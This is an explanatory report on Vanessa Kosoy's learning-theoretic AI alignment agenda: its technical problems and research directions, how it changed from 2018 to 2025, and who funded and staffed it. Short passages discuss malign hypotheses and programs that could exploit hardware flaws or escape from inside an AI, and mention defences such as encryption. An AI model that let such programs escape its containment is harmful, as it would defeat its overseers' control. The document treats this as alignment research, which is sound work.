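By 2023 most of what Kosoy and Appel had published was technical mathematics, and Kosoy kept having to explain in private what it was for. Many readers thought infra-Bayesianism was the whole programme, and without the rest of it they couldn't see how it related to alignment. Kosoy wrote *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* partly to correct this, and partly because she needed the wider context to explain PSI properly.

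Kosoy also wrote the article to recruit researchers. Nate Soares of MIRI had argued that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that adding people to an existing programme helps little. Kosoy thought this was untrue of her programme, because it had many well-defined problems that people could work on in parallel. She also hoped the article would help those competing for ALTER's prize. She was fairly optimistic that the agenda would lead to a solution, but less sure that it would do so in time. She had met no obstacle that cast doubt on the whole approach, but most of the work remained to be done.

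People asked Vanessa Kosoy why each subproblem mattered for alignment. Her general answer was that any fundamental question about agents matters. If an AI lacks some aspect of agency, it is probably too weak to protect humanity from unaligned AI. If it has that aspect and nobody understands why, it is probably unaligned, because alignment is a small target. This argument supports studying agents in general, but it doesn't help in choosing which questions to study, because it applies equally to every open question about agents.

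### Five problems with AIXI

Kosoy organises the theoretical part of the agenda around five shortcomings of AIXI:

1. Computational limits. AIXI is uncomputable, and limiting the running time of its hypotheses usually gives an agent that is computable but still far too slow.
2. Frequentist guarantees. AIXI does well on average over its prior but may do badly in a particular environment.
3. Value ontology. AIXI's utility depends only on what it observes, whereas people care about things they never see, such as how many people suffer from malaria.
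4. Cartesian privilege. AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis from the viewpoint of its own sensors.
5. Descriptive agent theory. AIXI is an ideal agent, but alignment also requires a way to tell which real systems are agents and what they want.

Some simpler priors, such as those over MDPs with few states, allow efficient learning. But the known ones require an environment without traps, usually have no preference for simple hypotheses, and can't express a sophisticated model of the world. When there are traps, even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard for a handful of deterministic hypotheses.

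The obvious fix for value ontology is to average over what the agent can't see. If $U(x)$ is the utility of a hidden state $x$, the agent can give an observation $d$ the value

$$U'(d)=\mathbb{E}[U(x)\mid d].$$

Suppose an AI that wants to end malaria reads a report of no cases. The report is accurate in one possible world and forged in another, where the disease is everywhere. If both worlds are equally probable, the report's average value is one half. An agent can have low regret by this measure and still fail completely in the world it is actually in. These averages also depend on each agent's own sensors, so they give no way to say that two agents want the same thing.

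For the fifth problem, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already proposed to measure a policy's intelligence by its expected reward under AIXI's prior. Kosoy objects that the result depends heavily on the programming language that defines the prior, and that it fixes the agent's goal in advance. Her alternative, ADAM, searches over both. With $K$ for description length in bits, the score of a policy $\pi$ is

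$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Big(\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\Big),$$

where $U$ is a utility function, $M$ is a universal programming language, and the minimum runs over policies $\pi'$ that do at least as well as $\pi$ at maximising $U$ under the prior that $M$ defines.

In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader pointed out that a very short program can optimise strongly by searching through an enormous number of possibilities. A program's ADAM score can't much exceed its length, so such a program would barely count as an agent. Kosoy agreed and said she regarded this version of ADAM as a toy model. A realistic version would also count computing time, preferably using the prior she hopes to find for the first problem.

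### The password game

Excluding traps doesn't by itself make good regret bounds possible. Suppose an agent enters one binary digit per round into a locked terminal. After 20 digits, the terminal either unlocks or clears the screen so the agent can start again. An unlocked terminal gives a reward of 1 in every round until the agent locks it, and a locked one gives 0. There is no trap, because the agent can always try again.

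There are $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible passwords. If all are equally likely and the agent never repeats one, it needs about 524,000 attempts on average. At 20 rounds per attempt, that is about 10.5 million rounds. Each wrong guess rules out only one password, so no other strategy needs fewer attempts on average.

By the usual measures, though, this environment is easy. Its description length $K$ is about 20 bits for the password, plus a few for the rules. Its diameter $\tau$ is the longest time that someone who knows the environment would need to get from one state to another. This is 39 rounds, up to 19 to finish a wrong entry and 20 to type the password. (Kosoy puts it at 20, which doesn't affect the argument.) She had hoped for a bound on the total regret over $T$ rounds of the form

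$$\tilde O\big(K^{\alpha}\,\tau^{\beta}\,T^{\delta}\big),\qquad \delta<1,$$

for some constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\delta$. Take $\alpha=\beta=1$ and $\delta=\tfrac12$, and ignore constant and logarithmic factors. After 10.5 million rounds, the bound is about 2.5 million. But the agent has only an even chance of having found the password by then, and its expected loss is about 7.9 million. If the password has 40 digits, and the horizon is again long enough for an even chance, the loss exceeds the bound by a factor of about 1,100. Other constants only postpone the failure, because each extra digit doubles the search while adding one bit to $K$ and two rounds to $\tau$.

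Multiplying the bound by $2^K$ would make it true here, but too loose to be useful elsewhere. For an environment that takes 100 bits to describe, the factor would be about $10^{30}$, even if all those bits described regularities that a good learner could infer.

Kosoy therefore wants to separate structure from randomness. One can describe an environment in two parts, a program and the data it runs on, whose combined length is within $c$ bits of the shortest possible description. Let $P$ be the length of the shortest program in any such description. The remaining $K+c-P$ bits count as random, and the new bound would be

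$$\tilde O\big(P^{\alpha}\,2^{\eta(K+c-P)}\,\tau^{\beta}\,T^{\delta}\big),$$

with another constant $\eta$. At the terminal, the rules are structure and the password is random, so the agent pays the exponential price only for the password. One can also put it in terms of the benchmark. If the password counts as chance, the agent no longer has to compete with someone who knew it in advance.

Nobody has proved this hoped-for bound. Alessandro Ronca and Giuseppe De Giacomo avoid the problem in a related setting by assuming that random actions have a high probability of reaching every state. But at the terminal, random digits succeed about once in a million attempts.

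### Eighteen directions

Kosoy proposes 18 lines of research on these problems, many of which bear on more than one of them.

| Aim | Directions |
|---|---|
| A practical prior | 1. Frugal compositional languages; 2. Deep learning theory |
| Nonrealizability | 3. Infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning; 4. Simplicity priors; 5. Regret relative to the closest hypothesis |
| Traps | 6. Metacognitive agents; 7. Approximate Bayesian planning; 8. Gradual discovery of safe actions |
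| Better regret bounds | 9. Learning which states matter; 10. Worlds with a background the agent can't affect; 11. A dimension for reinforcement learning; 12. Separating structure from randomness |
| Several agents | 13. Games in large populations; 14. Repeated games with noisy players; 15. Cooperation between copies and near-copies |
| Value ontology | 16. Rewards for unobserved facts |
| Recognising agents | 17. ADAM |
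| Cartesian privilege | 18. Infra-Bayesian physicalism |

Infra-Bayesian learning has only one entry of its own, but at least six others (1, 5, 6, 15, 16 and 18) use its ideas. Kosoy is right that it isn't the whole agenda, but it's easy to see why people think it is.

The directions also differ in maturity. Academic learning theorists already work on some of the regret bounds, while other directions, such as Direction 14, on whether cooperation can follow from ordinary game theory when players make small errors, consist of one example and a conjecture. Kosoy considers a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each player's move depends at most on the opponent's previous one. Suppose each player gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The players choose strategies at random, with probabilities proportional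 to $e^{\lambda u}$, where $u$ is the expected total payoff.

Suppose the horizon is about 1,000 rounds and $\lambda$ is 0.05. Against an opponent who always defects, tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the opponent) loses only 1 point in total, so a player chooses it almost as often as constant defection. But if both strategies are about equally common, tit-for-tat earns nearly 1,000 points more on average, because two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout, so players almost never choose constant defection. Kosoy conjectures that something similar holds in any repeated game if the players can use enough strategies of this simple kind.

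### What moved between 2018 and 2023

Most of the 2018 topics remain in the 2023 programme statement, but under different headings and with different proposed solutions. Both statements describe what Kosoy intended to work on, not how she and others spent their time.

| Subject | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| A world more complex than the agent | Incomplete and fuzzy models | Infra-Bayesian learning and two alternatives |
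| Traps | An adviser; a favourable world | Metacognition; approximate planning; discovery of safe actions |
| Human values | Protocols for learning from people | Superimitation, once the foundations are further along |
| Malign hypotheses | Delegation and encryption | Physicalism |
| Self-improvement | Low priority | Part of metacognitive agents |
| Computational limits | A later stage | Problem 1 |
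| Several agents | A test for the theory | A subproblem with three directions |
| Deep learning theory | Low priority | Low priority |

What Kosoy had called irreflexivity became the standard learning-theoretic problem of nonrealizability, and infra-Bayesianism had turned her 2018 proposal into a theory. She nevertheless lists two other approaches. One builds on a theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, who showed that a version of AIXI's predictor can learn the predictable part of a sequence even if the whole sequence is uncomputable. The other accepts some permanent loss if no hypothesis is exactly right. If $\mathcal H$ is the set of hypotheses, $\mu^*$ the true environment and $d$ a measure of distance, the regret would be at most

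$$o(T)+T\inf_{\mu\in\mathcal H}d(\mu,\mu^*).$$

An agent whose best hypothesis is at a distance of 0.05 might then lose up to 0.05 in every round forever. Kosoy shows that an infra-Bayesian law can express this standard too. The law adds $d(\mu,\mu')$ to the expected utility in each alternative environment $\mu'$ and takes the minimum. This is the 2018 rule for fuzzy models, with membership $1-d$. Kosoy knows of no way to get the results on Newcomb's problem or physicalism from either alternative, which is a reason to keep infra-Bayesianism at the centre.

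The 18 directions no longer include an adviser, although the only theorems in the agenda that handle traps rely on one. The nearest replacement is direction 8, in which an agent starts with some actions it knows to be safe and uses them to discover others. A robot that knows it can safely use the ground floor might find a building plan there showing which stairs will hold its weight. Kosoy would compare such an agent only with policies limited to actions it could discover to be safe in this way. With a rich prior, however, the agent could never be certain that a new action was safe.

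Direction 7 is about how close an efficient algorithm can get to Bayes-optimal planning. If a simple baseline policy has an expected utility of 0.2 and the optimal policy 0.8, an algorithm that achieves 0.5 gets half the possible improvement. The known hardness result doesn't rule out such a guarantee, but one would be much less likely if the problem turned out to be PSPACE-hard, which is probably worse than NP-hard. None of these ideas solves the two-button panel.

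The restatement gives learning human values a lower priority and a different method. Learning from people was one of the four parts of the outline and the subject of most of its theorems. In the restatement, Kosoy makes PSI "at best second priority" until the foundations are much more advanced. PSI resembles the brain analysis that Kosoy reserved for thought experiments in 2018, except that the AI has to find the person's program in its own hypotheses about the universe. This would avoid the problem of the declined chess game, because the program determines what the person would do in every situation. But it replaces protocols that people could try on a small scale with one that can't be used until most of the unfinished theory is complete.

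Malign hypotheses are no longer a separate part of the agenda. In 2018, Kosoy relied on an adviser to expose the false hypothesis in Mu's attack. She now traces the attack to the way an agent like AIXI measures simplicity, and hopes that physicalism will remove the cause. The restatement omits homomorphic encryption, her earlier defence against programs that escape from inside the AI, though the danger comes up again with metacognitive agents.

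Computation moved from a later stage to the top of the agenda's priorities. The 2018 outline had already asked for a broad prior that favours simple hypotheses and allows efficient learning, but Kosoy now treats this as part of the foundations rather than as a refinement to make once the guarantees are in place. For PSI she keeps a similar order, with computational requirements that tighten in stages. The first model need only be computable, and perhaps not even that. The next may use memory polynomial in the description length of its hypotheses, or time polynomial in the number of their states. The last has to run in time polynomial in the description length.

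### Frugal compositional languages

Kosoy wants what she calls a frugal universal prior. It should favour hypotheses with simple descriptions and be rich enough to contain sophisticated models of the real world. For each hypothesis, an agent should be able to find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the lengths of the description and the history so far. If there are no traps, an efficient algorithm should also be able to learn which hypothesis is true, with a good regret bound.

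All these conditions are hard to meet because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects. A world of $n$ objects with $m$ possible states each has $m^n$ states. Ten machines with ten states each have ten billion joint states, and an algorithm that lists them all will fail on worlds much simpler than a realistic one. But if the machines don't affect one another, describing each one separately takes only 100 states. An efficient agent has to exploit structure like this, so its hypotheses must be in a language that makes the structure visible.

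AIXI's hypotheses are programs in a general-purpose language. These programs can express any computable structure, but they can also run for an astronomically long time or never stop. Kosoy finds that adding a time limit works badly, perhaps because the limit is unrelated to how a program's parts fit together. She would prefer a "compositional" language, which builds large models from small ones using a few operations that each keep planning manageable.

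Her most concrete candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, has two operations. One combines parts that don't interact, like the ten machines. The other arranges processes by speed, with slow ones above fast ones. This develops the 2018 idea that slow processes barely change while fast ones settle. It might also give a precise meaning to instrumental values, roughly the things worth pursuing in a fast process because of their effect on a slow one. An agent can compute the optimal policy for any model in this language in time polynomial in the length of the model's description. But the agent must also learn the model, and in 2023 Kosoy still listed regret bounds for this learning as future work.

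The other candidates are string machines, which build automata from diagrams, and infra-Bayesian logic, in which a statement corresponds to an infradistribution instead of a set. The logic seems well suited to describing environments that are only partly known. However, Kosoy could not fully define its higher-order version because of technical difficulties. She could define the simpler first-order version, but it seemed a less natural fit. She had hints, but no proof, that the simplest version, propositional logic, might be easier to compute with than classical propositional logic.

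### Metacognitive agents

A metacognitive agent has a computer as well as its usual actions and observations. It can run any program on the computer and see the output, so it can hold uncertain beliefs about computations and learn about them from experience. Kosoy dropped the earlier name, Turing reinforcement learning, because "reinforcement learning" suggests an environment the agent can learn by trial and error.

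Suppose an agent wants to open a safe that has a six-digit code and destroys its contents if anyone enters a wrong one. The agent has a program that takes an hour to calculate the code. Instead of guessing, a metacognitive agent can believe that the code is whatever the program prints, without yet knowing what that is. It runs the program, reads the code and opens the safe at the first attempt.

The safe example also shows how strict a regret bound for such an agent should be. A bound that compared the agent only with policies that never use the computer would be too lenient, because an agent that left the safe alone would pass. No agent could satisfy a bound that compared it with one that knows every program's output from the start, since some programs run for longer than any agent will exist, and such a bound would lead back to something like AIXI. In later notes, Kosoy argues for an intermediate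 benchmark, an agent that knows how the code depends on the program but still has to run the program to get the code.

The agent can also describe the whole outside world by programs. Let $\zeta$ be a prior over environments, such as AIXI's, that a program could sample from if it had access to the outputs of all other programs. For every assignment $y$ of outputs to programs, let $Z(y)$ be the distribution over environments that results from using $y$ in the sampling. In the ordinary Bayesian case, the agent's belief is then

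$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\Theta}\big[Z(y)\big],$$

where $\Theta$ is its belief about computations. Kosoy describes this as putting beliefs about the world "inside quotation". The hypothesis "the world follows program $P$" is now short and easy to handle even if $P$ would take far too long to run.

This changes the form of the nonrealizability problem. If the world is computable, the agent has a hypothesis that describes it exactly, and the remaining problem is uncertainty about what programs output. No computable hypothesis can correctly specify the output of every program, so the agent still needs incomplete models, but only for its beliefs about computations.

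Learning about computations helps with traps because running most programs does no lasting harm. An agent can't safely experiment with falling off a cliff, but it can simulate the fall repeatedly. If it survives long enough, it can learn most facts about computations and use them to approximate the Bayes-optimal policy in the outside world. This helps with traps that are hard to foresee because the calculation is difficult, but not with the two-button panel, where no calculation reveals which button is good.

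Kosoy later sketched how this might work with two levels of learning. An agent has a prior for which planning is intractable, but it can compute what the prior predicts after any given history. It explores these predictions in simulation and looks for a simpler pattern, such as a rule that certain actions are always safe. A separate algorithm then uses the pattern to act. The resulting guarantee would be "opportunistic", meaning that the agent can use a simplification of this kind whenever its current beliefs have a useful one.

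The agent can improve itself because some of its hypotheses are about ways of learning. It may come to believe that a certain prior, written as a program, describes computations well, and can then learn from that prior instead of its original one. Kosoy presented a definition of a recursive version in a 2023 talk. Roughly, whenever the agent can consider a belief, it must also be able to consider the statement that the belief is true, with only a modest increase in complexity, and to use its conclusions in later learning. In 2018, by contrast, she had discussed changes to an AI's source code that an adviser would have to approve.

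Garrabrant induction deals with the same kind of uncertainty, but Kosoy gives four reasons why it isn't enough. It produces accurate beliefs but doesn't guarantee that an agent achieves its goals. It has no useful rate of convergence, because it learns from a fixed list of theorems and doesn't choose which programs to run. It doesn't account for realistic limits on computation, and it doesn't use what it has learned to improve its own learning.

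She looks for a practical method in research on how to learn automata, which are simple machines with finitely many states. Known algorithms can identify an automaton with a polynomial number of queries if they can test it on chosen inputs and receive a counterexample whenever they propose a wrong model. An agent with a computer can do the testing by running programs, and it can often get counterexamples by relying on its current model until a prediction fails.

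Assuming that computation is harmless is dangerous, because a program might exploit a flaw in the hardware or simulate a malign agent that finds a way out. The 2018 agenda called this problem the non-Cartesian daemon. In a footnote to the restatement, Kosoy suggests that randomly varying each program's exact code might help.

### What stayed the same

Kosoy stood by most of her 2018 philosophy, including preferring proofs and starting with simple models. She still models agents, including people, as maximisers of expected utility. Critics object that people behave irrationally and have no utility function. Kosoy replies that people often change their behaviour once they learn it is irrational, so the irrationality is probably a limitation or an error rather than a preference.

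Kosoy adds that anyone who asks which AI we should build already assumes that we have values and can choose according to them. That is a good reason to want some account of human values, but it doesn't show that a single utility function is the right one. She allows for more complicated models, such as one that treats a person as several agents, if the simple one proves inadequate.

Deep learning theory also remained a low priority. In 2018 Kosoy's main reason was that academics were already working on it, and she mentioned only in passing that the research might make AI more capable. By 2023 she gave that risk as a second reason. She advised alignment researchers to enter the field only if they were especially well placed and had the discipline to withhold dangerous results.

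At the same time, the subject had become more relevant to her plans. She thought it plausible that transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, already learn according to a frugal universal prior. If so, a theory of deep learning might reveal the prior she is trying to construct, and she gives up the most direct evidence of what such a prior looks like by leaving that theory to others. Her own language might also describe agents quite different from the ones companies are building.

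### Kosoy's update for 2025

Around the start of 2025, Kosoy added a review to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which she still considered the best overview of the programme. She was now working on frugal compositional languages herself. The problem was "still very much open", but her work on it had led to the results on predicting sets of labels. She also suspected that it was closely connected to categorical systems theory, a mathematical language for describing how systems fit together.

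Metacognitive agents seemed "increasingly important" to Kosoy, although an in-depth analysis was still to come. For interactions between several agents, she now favoured infra-Bayesian haggling, an approach that hadn't existed in 2023. Szucs was studying rewards for unobserved facts. Appel had made substantial progress on regret bounds. Kosoy noted that this work had important connections to Garrabrant induction and so began to unify two approaches to computational uncertainty. There were still more open problems than competent researchers to work on them.

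The published theorems don't follow this order of importance. The papers by Kosoy and Appel from 2024 and 2025 mostly extend direction 3, infra-Bayesian learning. When Kosoy posted her master's thesis on bandits, she wrote that it mattered partly because it strengthened confidence that infra-Bayesianism was viable at all. Metacognitive agents, by contrast, had a recorded talk and a collection of notes. Kosoy's *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* (2024) omit both metacognitive agents and physicalism, two of the ideas that most distinguish the 2023 agenda from ordinary learning theory.

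In later edits to the restatement, Kosoy renamed infra-Bayesian physicalism "Formal Computational Realism" and PSI "Computational Superimitation", and described the monotonicity problem as seemingly solved. Both new names refer to computation instead of physics. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal by Kosoy, also refers to bounded computation in its title, and still presents PSI as only one candidate for an alignment protocol.

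## Who paid for the work

Private donors and nonprofits concerned with existential risk paid for the agenda until 2024, when a British government agency joined them. Some grant amounts are public, but several others, including those for MIRI's support and the government contract, are unknown.

### The prize for the outline

In July 2018 Kosoy's outline won the first prize of $7,500 in the third round of the AI Alignment Prize, which Paul Christiano funded. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018), who ran the competition, received entries from 12 people. They found the outline much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject. Above all, they liked that it explained why Kosoy was working on her research problems, and did so concretely enough for people to disagree with her.

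Some alignment researchers complained that the competition mostly rewarded work its winners would have done anyway. The prize was small, but Kosoy said that without it she probably wouldn't have written the outline that founded the agenda, or would have written it much later, because she is usually reluctant to publish anything without a substantial theorem. She added that the outline had been worth her time regardless of the prize.

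### MIRI and the Long-Term Future Fund

Kosoy told Petillo that she began by posting her ideas on the forum LessWrong, which led to invitations to workshops. MIRI eventually offered to pay her for the research so she could do more of it and less other work. Her title of research associate in 2016 doesn't by itself show that MIRI was already paying her. It is unknown how much MIRI paid her or whether it ever paid Appel.

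Kosoy could work on the agenda full time only after she also got support from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which makes grants to reduce existential risk. A third-party grants database lists $100,000 from the fund in January 2023 for two years' salary. That is $50,000 a year, less than the lowest salary she had offered a prospective colleague in 2022. If this grant was the fund's first to her, she developed infra-Bayesianism and infra-Bayesian physicalism before she could work on them full time.

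By the December 2023 interview, MIRI had shifted from mathematical research to outreach and policy. According to Kosoy, it believed that dangerous AI would arrive too soon for anyone to develop the theory. Kosoy did not make the same shift. She expected dangerous AI to take several decades to arrive, and she thought that regulation could only delay it and that researchers would need to use the extra time to work on the foundations.

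MIRI doesn't seem to have stopped paying Kosoy immediately. In an undated application for further funding, she lists MIRI among her sources of funding for the past year, along with the British agency, whose support began around 2024. MIRI and the LTFF paid her personally, not her research group. It is unclear how MIRI's change of direction affected Appel, but he later worked for the American project that Kosoy managed.

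### ALTER's researcher and its prize

The Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), a charity in Israel, made the first known attempt to pay someone other than Kosoy to work on the agenda full time. David Manheim directs ALTER, and Kosoy was on its board. In April 2022 she advertised the post in *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*. The salary was between $60,000 and $180,000 a year, depending on the candidate's record, and the researcher could live almost anywhere. They could choose their own problems within the agenda but had to get results with little or no guidance. ALTER would judge the work by how much it was likely to reduce the risk from AI rather than by academic publications.

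The money came from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, through a programme that let selected people give away the fund's money. Manheim (2022) reported in *ALTER Israel* that by mid-2022 ALTER had hired a researcher for Kosoy's agenda.

In September 2022 ALTER announced a $50,000 prize for the best substantial contribution to the agenda submitted before 1 October 2023. Entrants could submit forum posts or a paper. Kosoy would choose three finalists, and each judge on a panel would give each finalist 0 to 4 points, for a maximum of 16. A finalist needed at least 12 points to win. Winners could also be considered for a job, and Kosoy wrote that hiring was her main reason for holding the competition. It was a way to find people who could do research without supervision, since ALTER promised contestants no mentoring.

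It is not clear whether anyone won. The rules required ALTER to announce a winner publicly, but its general updates for the end of 2023 and the end of 2024 don't mention the prize. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that no entry reached 12 points. ALTER (2025) later set up a separate annual AI Safety Research Prize with the Israeli Association for Artificial Intelligence. That prize is for AI safety research done in Israel, whatever its approach, and ALTER had chosen its first winner by mid-2026.

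FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, two months after ALTER announced the $50,000 prize. At the end of 2023, ALTER reported a settlement under which it returned all the FTX money it had not yet spent or committed, about two thirds of the original grant. In the same update, ALTER announced new money for the agenda. Lightspeed Grants gave $316,900 specifically for learning theory and mathematical alignment, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added $23,000, which ALTER could also use for general expenses.

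### A second organisation with a similar name

In 2023 a separate project, the *LTER (Learning-Theoretic Employment and Resources) Project*, started in the United States to employ researchers outside Israel. Its fiscal sponsor was Ashgro, an established nonprofit that receives and manages money for projects without a legal organisation of their own. Kosoy advised the project and managed its research, Manheim handled operations, and the project employed Gergely Szucs and Appel.

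The two organisations were independent but closely linked. ALTER supported the American project, which took over managing earlier funding for a researcher to work with Kosoy. ALTER also considered recommending that some of the Lightspeed money go to the project. ALTER didn't identify the source of the earlier funding, which may have been what remained of the FTX grant. At the end of 2023, Szucs was finishing a project on infra-Bayesian physicalism and planned to turn to regret bounds, so this money probably helped pay for his 2024 article on quantum mechanics.

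ALTER's total income is therefore a poor guide to what the agenda received. The EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience*, a page that Manheim last edited in May 2024, lists more than $1.2 million in grants to the Israeli charity:

- $423,000 from SFF
- $320,000 from the Future Fund, most of which ALTER returned
- $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants
- more than $150,000 from Effective Altruism Funds

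Only the Lightspeed money is listed there as funding for learning theory. ALTER works mainly on AI policy and has also spent years trying to get iodine added to Israel's table salt.

### The British government contract

In 2024 Kosoy joined ALTER as a researcher to work on Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to ALTER's description at the end of that year, Ashgro held the contract with ARIA, and ALTER was a subcontractor that employed Kosoy and supplied a little of Manheim's time as a manager. Kosoy led the research and managed a team based in the United States. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the project as "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", names ALTER as Kosoy's organisation, and marks the work as closed. The value of the contract is unknown.

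ARIA's support also made ALTER partly dependent on Kosoy's research for income. In 2022 the charity had raised money to hire someone to work on her agenda. By the end of 2024 it was short of money, because SFF had given it a small early grant but nothing in the main round. ALTER expected almost all its income for 2025 to come from contracts, chiefly the ARIA contract for Kosoy's research and a separate one with the research organisation RAND.

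### CORAL

Kosoy's group is now called the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL). Its founding date and founders are uncertain. ALTER described the American team without using the name in its updates for the end of 2023 and 2024, and SFF was using the name in 2025, so it probably dates from 2025 or shortly before. CORAL looks like a continuation of the LTER project, since Kosoy leads it, Appel works there and Ashgro receives its money. In her application, Kosoy lists only herself and Appel as the team.

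The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $140,000 from Jaan Tallinn for CORAL's general support. That amount includes a $50,000 "speculation grant" that SFF had awarded before the round ended. Evaluators estimate how much good additional money would do at each organisation, the donor decides how much weight to give each evaluator, and software calculates the amounts. SFF warns that some recommendations might not become final grants, but Kosoy lists SFF among the sources of money that CORAL had already spent.

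The largest part of the recommendation, $71,000, came from a panel of three evaluators that included Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the judges who had given the outline its prize in 2018. SFF doesn't publish evaluators' individual views, so it isn't clear whether Mowshowitz favoured CORAL. The group received about 0.4 per cent of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended in the round. Several individual researchers were recommended more, including John Wentworth ($258,000) and David Lorell ($230,000). SFF separately recommended $82,000 for ALTER in Israel.

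In her application on the crowdfunding site Manifund, Kosoy put CORAL's spending over the previous year at about $400,000. Its funding sources included ARIA, SFF, MIRI, the LTFF and a donor lottery run by the charity Effective Ventures. In a donor lottery, people pool their donations and a random draw decides which of them chooses where all the money goes.

She asked for about a year's salary, overheads and conference travel for a third researcher, who would help write papers on compositional learning, metacognitive agents or interactions between several agents. She listed three ways the hire could fail: CORAL might not find a suitable person, the person might not be skilled enough, or the chosen line of research might not work. The application raised no money. A mentorship programme that Kosoy had proposed in February 2025, which could have trained possible recruits, didn't go ahead either.

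CORAL's position was more secure by the middle of 2026. ALTER (2026) reported that Kosoy's work had funding until about the end of 2027, from "AISI / ARIA" and from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker. The funding covers her team and her own salary, which she still receives through ALTER. The charity now considers her research substantively separate from its own and provides only some administrative support. Kosoy is also a doctoral student in Shay Moran's group at the Technion, a university in Israel. On her forum profile, she describes her doctoral research and her work for CORAL and ALTER as the same. It is unclear whether the university pays her.

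In February 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which ARIA helps to fund. The new British money probably came from the Alignment Project, especially as ARIA lists Kosoy's earlier project as closed. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* includes learning theory among the fields it supports and reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries, which made the process much more competitive than the 2018 prize. The amounts CORAL received from AISI and Open Philanthropy are unknown.

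### How much money, for how many people

Four payments between 2018 and 2025 have known amounts and were clearly for Kosoy or the agenda.

| Source | Date | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 2018 | $7,500 | Kosoy |
| Long-Term Future Fund | January 2023 | $100,000 | Kosoy |
| Lightspeed Grants | 2023 | $316,900 | ALTER, for learning theory |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $140,000 | CORAL |
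| Total | | $564,400 | |

The figures aren't equally certain. SFF and the prize's organisers published their own amounts, though SFF's is a recommendation. The Lightspeed figure comes from ALTER, which received the money, and the LTFF figure comes from the third-party database.

The true total must be considerably higher than $564,400, because that would cover only about 17 months of CORAL's recent spending, and the agenda had been running for more than seven years by the end of 2025. The table leaves out all money from MIRI, ARIA and the donor lottery, as well as whatever ALTER kept of the FTX grant for a researcher. If that grant was part of the $320,000 from the Future Fund, ALTER kept roughly $107,000 of the $320,000. The $400,000 that CORAL spent in a year can't be added to the table, because some of it came from the LTFF and SFF and may already be counted there.

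This money supported very few people. The funders and organisations name only Kosoy, Appel and Szucs as working on the agenda. ALTER also hired a researcher in 2022, who may have been Szucs or a fourth person. If CORAL's $400,000 paid for only Kosoy and Appel, each accounted for about $200,000, including overheads and travel, which is plausible for experienced researchers. In that case, adding one more researcher would have increased the group's budget by up to a half.

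## Mentorship programmes, collaborators and what they produced

The agenda was short of researchers as well as money. Few mathematicians knew it well enough to choose a problem in it, so from late 2022 Kosoy tried to train newcomers, mostly through programmes that other organisations ran. The record of this work consists of announcements, which describe plans that weren't always carried out, and the participants' own work. It mostly omits people who left without publishing anything.

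### The MATS cohorts

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) matches newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for a few months. Kosoy first mentored there in winter 2022. By October 2023 she could point to three public pieces of work from that cohort, and she thought a fourth, still unpublished, was the most impressive. The public work included *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, on a language for describing hypotheses. Viktoria Malyasova's *Fixed points in mortal population games*, from March 2023, probably came from the same cohort. It is on LessWrong's list of posts about *Infra-Bayesianism*, and games in large populations are one of Kosoy's 18 directions.

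One scholar from this cohort, probably Gergely Szucs, took a long-term position working on the agenda. According to *Announcement*, Gergely and Kōshin's advertisement for a course that Szucs and Alex Flint ran in 2025, Szucs has a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had by then worked with Kosoy for two years. If he started in early 2023, he was not the researcher ALTER had hired by mid-2022.

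Kosoy joined the winter 2023–24 MATS round as a mentor too late to be included in the original announcement. On its *Agent Foundations* page, MATS sought applicants for her track who had proved difficult original theorems and could turn a vague idea into rigorous mathematics. Applicants also had to solve several mathematical problems. Kosoy offered her scholars a weekly hour-long group call, written answers within a day or two, and detailed comments on drafts.

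Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who reviewed that round for MATS, counted 429 applicants and 63 scholars across all mentors. Mentors each accepted 2.6 to 33 per cent of their applicants. The size of Kosoy's group is unknown, but two of her scholars, Ali Cataltepe and Hanna Gabor, published work in May 2024. Her field was unusual in the programme, where about half of the scholars' presentations were on interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained neural networks.

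### Teaching without a mentor

Kosoy had also planned to bring researchers to Israel for a short internship. She postponed it indefinitely in October 2023 because of the war, and suggested that anyone interested apply to her MATS track instead.

In November she published her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, which she had previously sent only to people who asked. She had held it back because she hadn't read all of the books cover to cover and thought there might be better ones. The list has many papers and more than a dozen textbooks on subjects from computational complexity to category theory. Her *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda* are recordings of talks she gave to the winter 2023–24 cohort.

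Szucs and Flint aimed their course at people with roughly the skill of a university mathematics student. It grew out of problems Szucs had written for an AI safety workshop in summer 2024. He and Flint wanted to teach everything needed to solve them, but this would have taken a long time, so they began with a six-week trial in March 2025. Szucs lectured and Flint, who signs as Kōshin, handled the logistics. Each week had a lecture, a discussion and about two hours of problems, on subjects such as MDPs, bandits and how much data a learner needs. The trial ended well before reaching infra-Bayesianism.

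The course cost $200, but funding from ARIA let the organisers refund $25 for each week attended and the last $50 on completion. They reported a "very promising number" of applications but did not give the figure. That October, Kosoy posted the recordings, homework and lecture notes in *Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*. The organisers had no plans for another round.

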